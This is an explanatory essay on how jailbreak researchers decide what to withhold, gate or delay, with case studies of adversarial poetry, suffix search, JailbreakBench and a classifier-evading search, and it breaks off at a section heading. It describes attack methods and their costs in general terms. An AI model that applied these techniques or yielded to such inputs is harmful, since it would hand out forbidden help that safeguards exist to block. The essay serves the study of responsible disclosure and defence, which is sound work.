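# Partial Release of Jailbreak Research: Withholding, Gating and Delaying Prompts, Code and Method Details

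## What a jailbreak paper contains, and why parts of it are held back

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its safety rules forbid. Chatbot companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon instructions or a fraudulent letter, and many also filter what users send and what the model returns. A jailbreak gets past these safeguards, usually using only text typed into the chat window. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early attempt at a systematic account, describes an attacker who modifies a request the model would refuse in order to get an on-topic answer to the original.

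Several kinds of people look for jailbreaks. Hobbyists have traded them on social media since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Criminals want help that models are meant to refuse. Developers pay outsiders to attack their models, as in the bounty programme at the AI company Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Academics and independent testers publish what they find. These groups also read each other's work. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) drew on research papers, public code repositories, forums and chat servers to assemble a set of test attacks for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, described in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Criminals can read the same papers, so researchers have to decide how much of their work to publish.

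### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests on which the attack gets a forbidden answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or another AI model. In slightly simplified form, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

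Here $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $K$ is the number of tries the attacker gets on each, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to request $q_i$ on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict. A request counts as broken if any of its $K$ answers passes.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues ran one attack, which translates requests into languages that are rare in training data, against three open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). The success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with an AI judge that followed written criteria for a useful harmful answer. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers reviewed merely translated the request back into English. The number of tries also matters. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try has about a 60% chance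 of working at least once in 90 independent tries, since $1-(1-0.01)^{90} \approx 0.6$.

Automated judges vary in accuracy, and it is not clear that any is accurate enough. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and answers. Agreement ranged from 56.0% for a phrase list to 90.7% for the open-weight model Llama-3-70B. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges did only slightly better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. That audit left out easy refusals because it covered only answers that an automated judge had already marked as harmful, but those are the answers counted as successes in a published ASR.

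An attack success rate (ASR) on its own is therefore of limited use to anyone deciding what to release. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two ASRs can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. Readers cannot check this without knowing the requests, the model's settings, the number of tries and the judge.

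### What a study produces

An artifact is anything a study produces that its authors could release. The table lists the artifacts of a typical jailbreak study, with the main use of each to an attacker and to another researcher.

| Artifact | What an attacker would want from it | What a fellow researcher would want from it |
|---|---|---|
| The idea: why the attack works, in general terms | A direction to try, with most of the work still to do | A hypothesis to test and a hint towards a defence |
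| The full method: steps, settings, templates | A recipe for fresh prompts once the developer blocks the old ones | Enough detail to write an independent version |
| Code | The same recipe without the skill or time that writing it takes | The small choices that the text leaves open |
| Attack prompts: the exact text sent to the model | A working input to paste in, for as long as it works | The same input, to see whether the reported number holds |
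| Harmful requests | Very little, since attackers know what they want to ask | A common test set |
| Model outputs | The forbidden content itself, if it is accurate | A way to score the answers again without querying the model |
| Logs: every query, with dates, settings and failures | Signs of which attempts came close | The number of tries and the exact model version |
| Scoring tools | Automatic feedback that speeds up a search | The same judge, and a chance to measure its errors |

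Researchers and attackers use attack prompts in nearly the same way, by pasting them into a model to see them work. The harmful requests and scoring tools, by contrast, help researchers a lot and attackers little. The risk of publishing model outputs depends on the subject, since an insult from a jailbroken model is harmless to reprint but a synthesis route is not.

### Three things a reader may want to do

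"Reproducing" a jailbreak paper can mean at least three different jobs, and each needs different artifacts.

Checking a reported result means running the same prompts on the same model, which requires the attack prompts, the harmful requests, the exact model version and settings, and the judge. A reader who has the saved outputs and the judge can do part of this check by rescoring the outputs, without running the model. That would catch a lenient judge, but not an invented or mistaken output.

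Rerunning a method means using a paper's procedure to produce new prompts and a new measurement. This requires the full method, preferably the code, along with the requests and the judge, but not the original prompts.

To test the general claim, a researcher checks whether the attack works on models the authors never tried, either by sending those models the original prompts or by running the method afresh against each one. The same judge has to score the responses from every model, or the results won't be comparable.

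Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, did the second and third jobs separately. They had AI agents turn 30 jailbreak papers into working programs, 22 with the help of the original authors' code and 8 from the paper's text alone. First they ran each program under that paper's own conditions, matching the requests, the target model and, where feasible, the judge. The new ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. Then they ran all 30 programs against ten models with one set of requests and one judge, to learn which attacks and which models were stronger.

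If rerunning a jailbreak method gives a success rate close to the published one, that is decent evidence that the method works, but a very different rate is hard to interpret. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported an 84% success rate on new requests against the open-weight model Llama-2-7B-Chat. When Chao and colleagues ran the published code against the same model a year later, with one freshly optimised prompt per request, they got 3%. They attributed the gap mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge, which is plausible, but a new run cannot confirm it. Someone with the 2023 prompts and outputs could score them with the 2024 judge to see how much of the 84% remains.

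The fourth job is rebuilding, which means recreating withheld prompts or code from the parts that were published. Authors who withhold material would like to make this difficult. Researchers rebuild because they have no other way to check the work, but attackers can do it too. Fang and colleagues made eight programs from text alone, which shows that a well-written method section can be enough.

### Differences that change what a release gives away

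Which part of a jailbreak paper is sensitive depends on how the researchers found their prompts. A person who writes a jailbreak by hand produces a readable text, often a role-play scenario, and anyone who understands the trick can write another, so the sensitive part is the idea or the wording. A search program tries many changes to a prompt and keeps those that work. The result may be a string of near-gibberish, often a suffix that the attacker adds to the end of a request. Nobody could guess such a suffix from a description, but anyone with the program can make as many as they like, so the sensitive part is the code.

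Some methods mix the two. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) started with 77 hand-written templates that people had shared online, each with a gap for any harmful question, and used a program to rewrite and recombine them. One template that worked on an older version of ChatGPT failed on the updated one, but worked again once they put extra text in front of it. Timm and colleagues (2026) adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected that developers had blocked the popular wordings but that the underlying mechanisms would still work.

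Where the target model runs also matters. If users reach it through a company's service, the company can block a prompt, add a filter or close the attacker's account. These measures limit misuse but make results harder to check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models because companies update or retire them without notice and often suspend accounts that send harmful requests in bulk. With an open-weight model, no one can recall or patch the copies that people have already downloaded, so anyone can check a result years later, but an attack also keeps working.

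Attacks developed on open-weight models can also work on commercial ones. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes on small open-weight models and then tried them on commercial models, which is called a transfer attack. On 388 test requests, at least one of their suffixes got a forbidden answer 86.6% of the time from GPT-3.5, 46.9% from GPT-4, 66.0% from Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% from Claude 2. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had not planned to attack proprietary models, but Zifan Wang tried the attack on ChatGPT while they were discussing the earlier result, and it worked.

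Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they work for. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few, while a universal jailbreak is a single input that works for many different harmful requests. There is no fixed threshold for "many". Timm and colleagues require an ASR above 75% within one area of misuse, such as chemical weapons or hacking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail score that an unprotected model would earn. Publishing a universal jailbreak therefore gives readers a tool they can reuse, whereas a narrow one gives away roughly one answer.

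How useful that tool is to an attacker depends on how easily they could get another. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 by randomly combining known techniques, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278 each. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates are based on a toolkit that experts had already built, so a novice would pay more. Even so, withholding one more prompt for Grok 4.5 protects very little, while withholding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would protect more.

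### Two release decisions from July 2023

Researchers faced these choices from the start, and two papers from the same month made them differently. Wei and colleagues wrote their attacks largely by hand, guided by a theory of why safety training fails, and their best attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried. They told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks before submitting the paper. They described in general terms how they had built their strongest attacks but left out the exact prompts, to make misuse harder while the companies dealt with the problem.

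A few weeks later, Zou and colleagues released much more. They published their search code, a step-by-step description of the method, and AdvBench, their collection of harmful requests. Before publication, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The paper's discussion section does print only two fragments of machine-found suffixes instead of whole ones, "to mitigate harm", and the sample answers leave out detailed dangerous instructions. It is hard to see what printing only fragments achieved, since the code can generate new suffixes. On the project's website, Zou and colleagues warned that some of the exact strings shown there would probably stop working because the companies now knew of them.

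They thought it important to disclose the research "in full" because the techniques were simple to implement, had appeared in similar forms before, and were within reach of "any dedicated team". They also judged the added harm to be small for the time being, since hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread. One of the team, Matt Fredrikson, told Carnegie Mellon that learning to mount such attacks is often the first step towards a strong defence.

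I would separate the parts of this argument that are still convincing from the part that no longer is, if only because later papers use the same reasoning.

The code did let other people test the claims, and without it Chao and colleagues could not have run the attack on new requests. But "any dedicated team" leaves out people working alone, whom ready-made code helps most. The phrase "for the time being" also no longer applies. Zou and colleagues expected the risks to grow as people adopted language models more widely, including in systems that act on their own. The models have also become more capable, and Timm and colleagues write that by 2026 models were starting to cross their developers' own high-risk thresholds. Anyone who cites the 2023 paper as a precedent today needs a new estimate of the harm.

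In September 2023 Yu and colleagues took a middle position, publishing their code and models but offering the finished templates only to people with verified educational email addresses. In 2024 Chao and colleagues opened a public archive of attack prompts, noting that the field had been hesitant to share them.

### Two demands and five practices

All of these researchers were trying to limit misuse while letting readers check alarming results. To limit misuse, they tried to give attackers as little as possible that was not easily available elsewhere. Checks matter because false claims also do damage, since developers may spend effort on a weakness that does not exist, or a weak attack may make a poor defence look strong. These aims conflict because the artifacts needed to check whether a jailbreak works are often the ones that make it usable.

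Researchers who want to publish something short of everything have five main practices to choose from:

- They publish the method but withhold the attack prompts, so that an attacker has to produce new ones.
- They withhold the code or leave details out of the method (redaction), which makes producing new prompts harder as well.
- They share the withheld material on request, with people who apply and meet stated conditions (gated access).
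- They demonstrate the attack only on retired, patched or open-weight models, so that the published examples do not work directly on a current commercial service.
- They notify the developers and delay publication for an agreed period (an embargo), to leave time for a fix.

Most release decisions combine several of these measures. Wei and colleagues withheld prompts and gave the developers notice. Yu and colleagues gave notice and gated their templates. Timm and colleagues published abridged transcripts of successful jailbreaks and sent the unredacted versions only to the companies whose models had failed.

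## Publishing the method but withholding the attack prompts

Wei and colleagues described their attacks in 2023 but kept the exact text private. Authors who do the same must decide how much detail to give about how they built the prompts and how finely to break down the results, possibly down to one success rate per prompt. They usually withhold full model answers too, because an answer can contain the forbidden content and reveal most of the question. Some also print a harmless example built the same way as the real prompts.

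A harmless stand-in for a withheld prompt shows readers what sort of text the models received, so they can judge how hard it would be to write a similar prompt. It does not help them check the attack's success rate, because models would not be expected to refuse it.

### The adversarial poetry study

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in ordinary prose will answer it in verse. The team, from the AI safety company DEXAI and Sapienza University of Rome, wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each containing one harmful request. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six about hacking, three about manipulating people and three about AI systems escaping human control. They sent each poem once to 25 models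 from nine companies. They used votes from three open-weight models to judge whether each answer was unsafe, and human annotators checked 600 answers from across the study.

The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time (310 of 500). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

The paper describes the structure that every poem follows, a short scene that ends in one explicit instruction. It also lists each poem's topic and success rate, from 84% for one about code injection to 24% for one about psychological abuse. It omits the poems themselves and instead prints a six-line verse about a baker's oven that ends by asking how to make a layered cake.

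Landymore reports in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* that Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, told The Verge that the poems were too dangerous to publish, but also that they were something "that almost everybody can do". If the second remark is right, most of the danger lies in the idea, which the paper's title reveals, and publishing the poems would spare an attacker only the trial and error of finding ones that work.

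"Universal" in the title means that the technique works on many models and topics. Each poem is a narrow jailbreak because it contains a single request, so someone with a different question would have to write a new poem. The reusable part is the procedure for turning requests into verse.

### How much the withheld poems protected

In the study's other experiment, Bisconti and colleagues had the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 1,200 harmful requests as poems, each in a single pass, so the results did not depend on anyone's skill as a poet. The requests came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons. Across the same 25 models, the prose requests got an unsafe answer 8.08% of the time and the verse versions 43.07%. The paper's abstract gives success rates "up to 18 times higher", but that figure applies only to Qwen3-Max, and the average rise was about fivefold.

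Anyone could attempt a similar conversion from the paper's description, which suggests that keeping the 20 poems private protected rather little. The 62% and 43% success rates are not comparable, so the 19-point difference between them does not measure how much withholding the poems reduced attackers' success.

The hand-written poems concentrate on four severe kinds of misuse, while the 1,200 converted requests are spread evenly over 12 categories that include defamation and intellectual property. The success rate of the converted requests ranged from 36.54% for sexual content to 52.78% for privacy, so the mix of topics alone can change the average. The results also don't include a success rate for prose versions of the 20 hand-written requests, so nobody can tell how much of the poems' 62% success rate is due to the verse.

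DeepSeek-R1's instructions also included five of the withheld poems as examples of style. An outsider would have to write new examples and might get worse results. The hand-written set appears in the results table as the "Top 20" poems, which may mean that the team picked the best from a larger number. If so, a typical poem would score below 62%.

The results for individual models are more informative than the averages. This table shows some of them.

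| Model | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests converted to verse | 20 hand-written poems on other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.81% | 76.71% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.15% | 66.73% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82% | 8.94% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.06% | 9.69% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.01% | 5.45% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1.10% | 6.14% | 10% |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% | 62% |

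The automatic conversion worked on at least two thirds of the requests to DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an attacker had little need for the private poems. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b and the two Claude models answered fewer than 10% of the converted requests but between 35% and 50% of the hand-written poems. Perhaps the team wrote better verse than DeepSeek-R1 did, or perhaps these models were weaker on the topics the team chose. Each percentage for the hand-written poems is also based on only 20 answers. If the gap is real, withholding the poems gave the most protection to models whose own defences were already fairly good.

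The team could have made a fairer comparison by running the 20 private requests through the automatic conversion, so that both figures covered the same requests. Using style examples from someone outside the project would also have shown what an attacker without the poems could achieve.

### Follow-ups and replications

The same laboratory has published two more studies of this kind. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) placed harmful requests inside 40 short science-fiction stories. The paper prints a template with a label in place of the harmful passage and reports a 71.3% success rate across 26 models. A table whose caption refers to "the top ten performing prompts" gives the same overall figure, so it is unclear whether the rate covers all 40 stories or only the best ten. The difference matters a great deal, and a reader with the stories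 and the models' answers could work out which is right.

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, examined the internals of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to find out why verse works. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the AILuminate requests in prose and 46.92% in verse. They write that they do not release "a direct reusable attack dataset", but their appendix prints the template of the instruction given to DeepSeek-R1, along with shortened style poems. This gives attackers a better starting point than the 2025 description did, even though the 20 poems are still private. A team that expects to write several papers about one attack should decide at the start what it will withhold from all of them.

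Both studies support the original finding, but neither is an independent replication, since many of the same people worked on all three. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, had already noted that the poetry result had not been independently replicated, and argued that keeping the poems private made peer validation harder.

An outsider can still test the general claim by writing new poems or by converting the openly licensed AILuminate requests into verse. If the attack then fails, that might only mean that the new poems were worse than the originals.

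### What a replacement costs

Withholding a prompt protects people only to the extent that replacing it takes an attacker money, time or skill. Timm and colleagues estimated that a universal jailbreak costs about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran 1,000 random combinations of 67 techniques against each model and divided the spending by the number of universal jailbreaks.

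An average of this kind is too low for someone who needs a single reliable jailbreak. Such an attacker may waste money on near-copies of a failed idea, and has to test a promising candidate many times to be sure of it. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on 103 requests to see whether they succeed at least 75% of the time. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

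$$\text{cost} = c\,(8 + 95s)\cdot\frac{N}{W}\cdot r$$

Here $c$ is the average price of one attempt and $s$ is the average chance that a candidate survives the first test. The 95 is the number of extra requests a survivor needs to reach 103. $N$ is the number of candidates, $W$ is the number expected to pass both tests, and $r$, which is at least 1, corrects for successful candidates that are near-copies of each other.

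By this estimate, a universal jailbreak outside biology costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area of misuse. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for either model, and Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. The same minimum applies to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every area the team tested.

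The right decision can therefore differ between two prompts for the same model. A capable attacker can find a chemistry jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $100, so withholding one gives little protection, whereas a biology jailbreak would be rare and worth withholding. A universal jailbreak published with its success rate is especially useful to an attacker, who no longer has to search for a prompt or confirm that it works. Publishing only the success rate leaves the attacker to do both.

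These prices could be too high or too low for a real attacker. They cover only fixed prompts, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that keep adjusting a prompt in response to the target's answers, which can work better against strong defences. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some of the working jailbreaks used building blocks that can be found online in about fifteen minutes, but that combining them and scoring the results takes more skill. Skill makes a large difference. When an experienced tester chose the combinations by hand, 385 out of 500 worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 in at least one area, and 231 did against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

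Withholding a prompt is most likely to stop people without that skill. Some evidence on this comes from prompt injection, a related kind of attack in which someone slips instructions into text that an AI system reads. In *What Victims Take Away* (2026), a study of players who attacked one another this way, 64% of the reuses copied the received attack character for character. The rest differed only in capital letters or spacing, so the figure leaves out anyone who reworded an attack. In one check, receiving an attack raised the chance that a player would use that text by 1.42 percentage points, compared with 0.01 points for other texts by the same attacker.

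Exact copies are also the easiest to block. In the same study, a change to the defences cut the success rate of the exact text by 47.4 percentage points, but that of a loosely defined family of similar attacks by only 16.5. Timm and colleagues had adapted public jailbreaks for this reason. A published prompt for a commercial service is therefore most dangerous before the company reacts, while one for an open-weight model may stay that dangerous indefinitely.

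### Publishing the code but keeping the prompts

A team can also publish the program that generates jailbreaks but withhold the prompts it produced. *Papillon* (2024) is a useful case for judging this choice because its attack code is public. The program starts without any existing jailbreaks, has a language model write and revise prompts for each harmful question, and uses two other models to decide which attempts worked. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 80% against GPT-4 and 74% against Gemini Pro.

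Once a program like this is public, withholding the prompts does little to stop anyone who can run it. Each prompt is specific to one question, so an attacker with a new question would need the program anyway. Withholding the prompts would still stop people who can paste a prompt but cannot set up the code or pay for the queries.

Releasing the code without the prompts helps other researchers more than a method description alone, because they can rerun the search and compare it with other attacks. They still cannot check the reported success rate, because a new run produces new prompts. Authors who publish code could, at little extra risk, add a small sample of prompts for mild requests so that readers can see whether the judge's verdicts were sensible.

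Some teams withhold the code as well, and the next section looks at how easily others can rebuild it from the paper.

### The case for publishing the prompts

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, disagreed with the decision to keep the poems private and wrote, "They should release their data." The year before, Chao and colleagues had complained that many jailbreak studies are impossible to reproduce, partly because researchers withhold their prompts, and noted that some public collections had gone offline.

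The JailbreakBench archive holds the prompts, the models' responses, the judge's verdict on each, the attack's settings and the number of queries it used. Other teams can submit new attacks, and the organisers reserve the right to inspect submissions by hand and flag those with many false successes. Within two months of the first version, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using parts of the benchmark.

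A shared archive of attack prompts lets people test several defences on the same inputs, so a reader can separate the strength of a defence from the luck of a new search for prompts. Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on the open-weight model Vicuna and sent them again with defences switched on. One defence, a perplexity filter, blocks text that looks improbable as ordinary language. It cut the success of machine-found suffixes from 80% to 3%, but had no effect on a popular hand-written template, which still worked 90% of the time. Another defence, which checks the prompt again after deleting parts of it, cut the template's success to 1%.

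The archive is a limited test of a defence because an attacker who knows about the defence can design a prompt to get round it. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that success with old prompts is therefore only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. The hand-written template also failed on every request to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had blocked it.

They gave three reasons for thinking that openness would do more good than harm. The code for most attacks was already public, so attackers could make their own prompts. Most of the information in the models' answers was available through search engines. And developers could make models more resistant by training them on the archived prompts.

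The point about code is convincing for an attack that is already public, but it doesn't cover a new one. The point about search engines is now weaker for the most dangerous topics because models are more capable, though it still seems right for something like a phishing email. It also applies only to the answers in the archive, and someone could use a reusable template to ask a much more harmful question than the one its authors tested.

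Training on known prompts is useful, but large developers can do it without publication. Chao and colleagues sent their material to leading AI companies before releasing it, and a team that keeps its prompts private can do the same. Academics who work on defences would still miss out, as would small developers whom the team doesn't think to contact. Training on exact prompts may teach a model to refuse only those wordings. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a general template for later tests, and this requires the prompt or a very good description of it.

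### Checking and defending without the prompts

Even without the prompts, readers can check whether some of a paper's results are consistent. In the poetry paper, the success rates by model and by poem both average 62%, as they should if they describe the same 500 answers. But the text gives a range of 45% to 55% for Anthropic's models, while the table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. The table is probably right, since its figures across all models average 62%.

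Readers cannot check whether the poems still contain the requests that Bisconti and colleagues say they contain. The researchers acknowledge that putting a request into verse shifts its meaning slightly. Their scoring rules also count willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer gives no instructions. A vague poem could therefore get a vague answer and still count as a success. The later paper on stories drops that criterion, so its 71.3% success rate and the poems' 62% measure slightly different things.

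Without the poems, it is also hard to tell what caused the effect. Queiroz objected that the study did not control for vocabulary complexity, so unusual language might explain the result as well as poetry does. Someone with the 20 poems could test this by rewriting them in equally unusual prose and comparing the results. The team named its judges and chose open-weight models so that others could audit the scoring, but outsiders have no answers to the hand-written poems for those judges to score.

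Authors can reduce these losses without printing any working prompts on dangerous topics. They can run the same method on public requests, as the poetry team did, and use style examples they are willing to publish. They can report the success rate for prose versions of the private requests, and release the judge's instructions and each judge's vote on every answer. If they wrote more prompts than they tested, they can say how many they wrote and how they chose which to test. They can also let selected researchers see the original prompts, on terms discussed in a later section.

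Besides a credible success rate, defenders need a way to check whether a fix works. A company that receives the 20 poems can block them and report that the problem is fixed, even though new poems may still work. Outsiders can test for this by writing their own poems, but without the originals they cannot check whether the company has blocked those, or whether a later update has let them through again.

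## Withholding code and leaving out method details

Authors who keep their code private still publish a description of the method, and anyone can try to write a new program from it. Some also redact the description. Both practices remove some of what a reader needs to rebuild the attack. A paper without code usually leaves out small choices that its authors didn't think worth writing down, such as how often the program retries a failed request. A redacted paper also leaves out steps or settings that its authors know are important.

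### How much AI agents can rebuild from a paper

The best measurements for papers without code come from Fang and colleagues, who used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into programs. They built 30 attacks from 26 papers, four of which supplied two variants each. For each attack, one AI model turned the paper into a specification, another wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the specification line by line and sent back corrections. Writing a program took 28.2 minutes on average, without human help, and 82% of runs finished within an hour.

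On average, the rebuilt attacks' scores were very close to the published figures, but the 22 attacks built with the original authors' code scored about 2 points above them and the eight built from text alone scored about 4.5 points below (85.6% against 90.0%).

A loss of 4.5 points would make little difference to an attacker. The weakest of the eight text-only programs still succeeded on 75% of requests. Some of the loss may not come from the missing code, because human judges originally evaluated three of these attacks, while Fang and colleagues used an AI model. The two groups also contain different attacks, so the difference between them does not show how much the code helped.

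To measure that, Fang and colleagues had agents build five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and its code, which the agents could read but did not run. The programs built from the paper alone averaged 66.5%, and those built with the code averaged 86.3%. The papers' reported figures averaged 77.0%. The table shows how much each attack gained from the code.

| Attack | Lines in the program built with the code | Published ASR | Points gained from the code |
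|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 118 | 87.1% | 5.3 |
| ABJ | 501 | 82.1% | 5.2 |
| SATA-ELP | 665 | 48.0% | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 665 | 68.0% | 34.8 |
| GTA | 1,385 | 100.0% | 48.6 |

The five gains average 20.8 points, slightly more than the 19.8 that the two overall averages imply, so one of the printed figures is probably a little off. More importantly, Fang and colleagues picked recent methods, attacks that had beaten their published figures by the most, and one older attack for comparison. That choice favours attacks for which the code helped, so the typical benefit is probably smaller than 20 points.

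According to Fang and colleagues, the code rarely added a new idea and mainly specified low-level choices, such as default settings and the exact answer format required of the target model. Even without the code, the agents' version of SATA-ELP succeeded 54.3% of the time, more than its inventors had reported.

Withholding code therefore protects an attack with a complex implementation much better than one that consists mainly of a well-written prompt. Sixteen of the 30 attacks produce a single crafted prompt in one pass. Papers on such attacks often print the template, and the agents had instructions to copy printed templates word for word. In those cases, withholding a hundred lines of code does almost nothing to prevent reproduction.

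The rest of the code has also become easier to replace. On average, 82.5% of each finished program came from a shared library that handles jobs common to all attacks, such as sending requests and logging the answers. Fang and colleagues have published their code, so someone rebuilding an attack now has to supply only the part specific to it. They acknowledge that their system may make misuse easier and call for responsible release practices.

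None of these tests used a deliberately redacted paper. Fang and colleagues excluded attacks that use images and attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as the search program Zou and colleagues published in 2023. They included only papers that reported results on two common sets of harmful requests, and most of the target models in the rebuilding test were versions of GPT-4.

### Missing code hurts checkers more than attackers

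A rebuilt attack that works half the time is still useful to an attacker, who can run it again, but it can't establish whether a paper's published success rate is right. The published attack success rate for GTA was 100%, but a version built from the text alone worked only about half the time. A reader without the code could easily have concluded that the paper was wrong.

Even with the original code, the agents' program for an attack called ISA scored 16 points below the published figure. The program's logic matched the original, and Fang and colleagues suspect the gap came from small differences in how it formatted messages and limited the length of answers. A team that keeps its code private can still publish these settings, which help people check the result but are of little use to an attacker who does not have the rest.

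A published ASR can also help people rebuild an attack, as Fang and colleagues' method shows. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of the paper's figure, they sent a longer-running agent back to find the fault. Six attacks, two of them text-only, needed this extra pass, which cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Anyone rebuilding an attack can check for faults in the same way if the paper gives a precise ASR and the test conditions. That is no reason to withhold the number, since a jailbreak paper without a success rate is of little use, but authors should count it as part of what they have released.

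### A paper redacted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, withheld much more than its code. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026) describes an automated search that finds universal jailbreaks. The search works against two of the strongest public defences, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI uses for GPT-5. Both are separate models that screen conversations for harmful content.

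The team published the central idea, outline code (a step-by-step plan that a computer cannot run as it stands), the theory behind it, the cost of the attacks, and one example string that works on a simple test classifier. They withheld:

- the strings that worked on the two commercial systems, and the program that found them
- techniques that made the search faster and more stable
- the hand-written jailbreaks they used to get past the main model's own refusals
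- extra methods for drawing out detailed answers.

They write that these details "are not necessary to understand the core BPJ algorithm" (BPJ is their abbreviation for the attack). This is a sensible test for what to redact, because it separates what readers need to understand a result from what they need to use it. It also fits Fang and colleagues' finding that low-level choices made the difference between a weak program and a strong one.

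Some of the withheld items are easier to replace than others. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a post that accompanied the paper, describes jailbreaks for the main model as much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. Withholding the hand-written jailbreaks therefore adds little, and most of the protection has to come from withholding the search techniques.

Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both replicated it with AISI. They gave three reasons for publishing. The attack exploits a basic property of classifiers, so companies cannot simply patch it. Sophisticated attackers are probably exploring similar ideas already. Defenders also need to know to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because the search for a jailbreak triggers many warnings even though the finished jailbreak triggers few.

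The argument about defenders is the strongest, but it does not justify everything in the paper. A company can act on knowing that the search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, but the outline code is more useful to people who want to study or repeat the attack. If the best attackers are already close, as the argument about sophisticated attackers claims, redaction mainly slows down people with less skill or time.

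### How well AISI tested its redactions

Few authors test whether their redactions work. Davies and colleagues tested theirs by watching experienced research engineers try to implement the attack from the public paper. They concluded that reproducing the attack would require substantial further research and development. UK AISI reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help.

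Both observations are useful, but neither measures the effect of the redactions well. Davies and colleagues do not report how many engineers took part, how long they had, whether they used AI coding agents or how far they got. The company researcher had help from people who knew the missing details, so the several weeks mostly reflect how difficult the attack is to build. Someone without that help would presumably take longer, but nobody has reported how much longer.

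Other barriers would remain even if the code leaked. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the attack and ran it on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. They expect that a company would ban an ordinary account after so many warnings. The search cost only about $330 for Anthropic's system and $210 for OpenAI's, so money would not stop many people. Account bans would probably stop some of them, whether or not the paper is redacted.

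The redactions leave outside researchers without the strings or the questions, some of which Anthropic supplied, so they cannot check the headline scores on the two commercial systems. They could more easily test the results on the simple test classifier, an ordinary OpenAI model that Davies and colleagues instructed to spot harmful requests. The paper contains those instructions and the target questions, and a successful search took only 25,000 to 30,000 queries. A reader could write a version of the search and see whether it beats simpler methods by roughly the reported factor of five. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the missing stability techniques might be the cause.

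Publishing a fairly complete experiment on a harmless target and redacting the work on live systems is still a good model for other teams. Readers can then test the scientific claim without being given a working attack on a product.

### Whether Anthropic rebuilt the attack or received it

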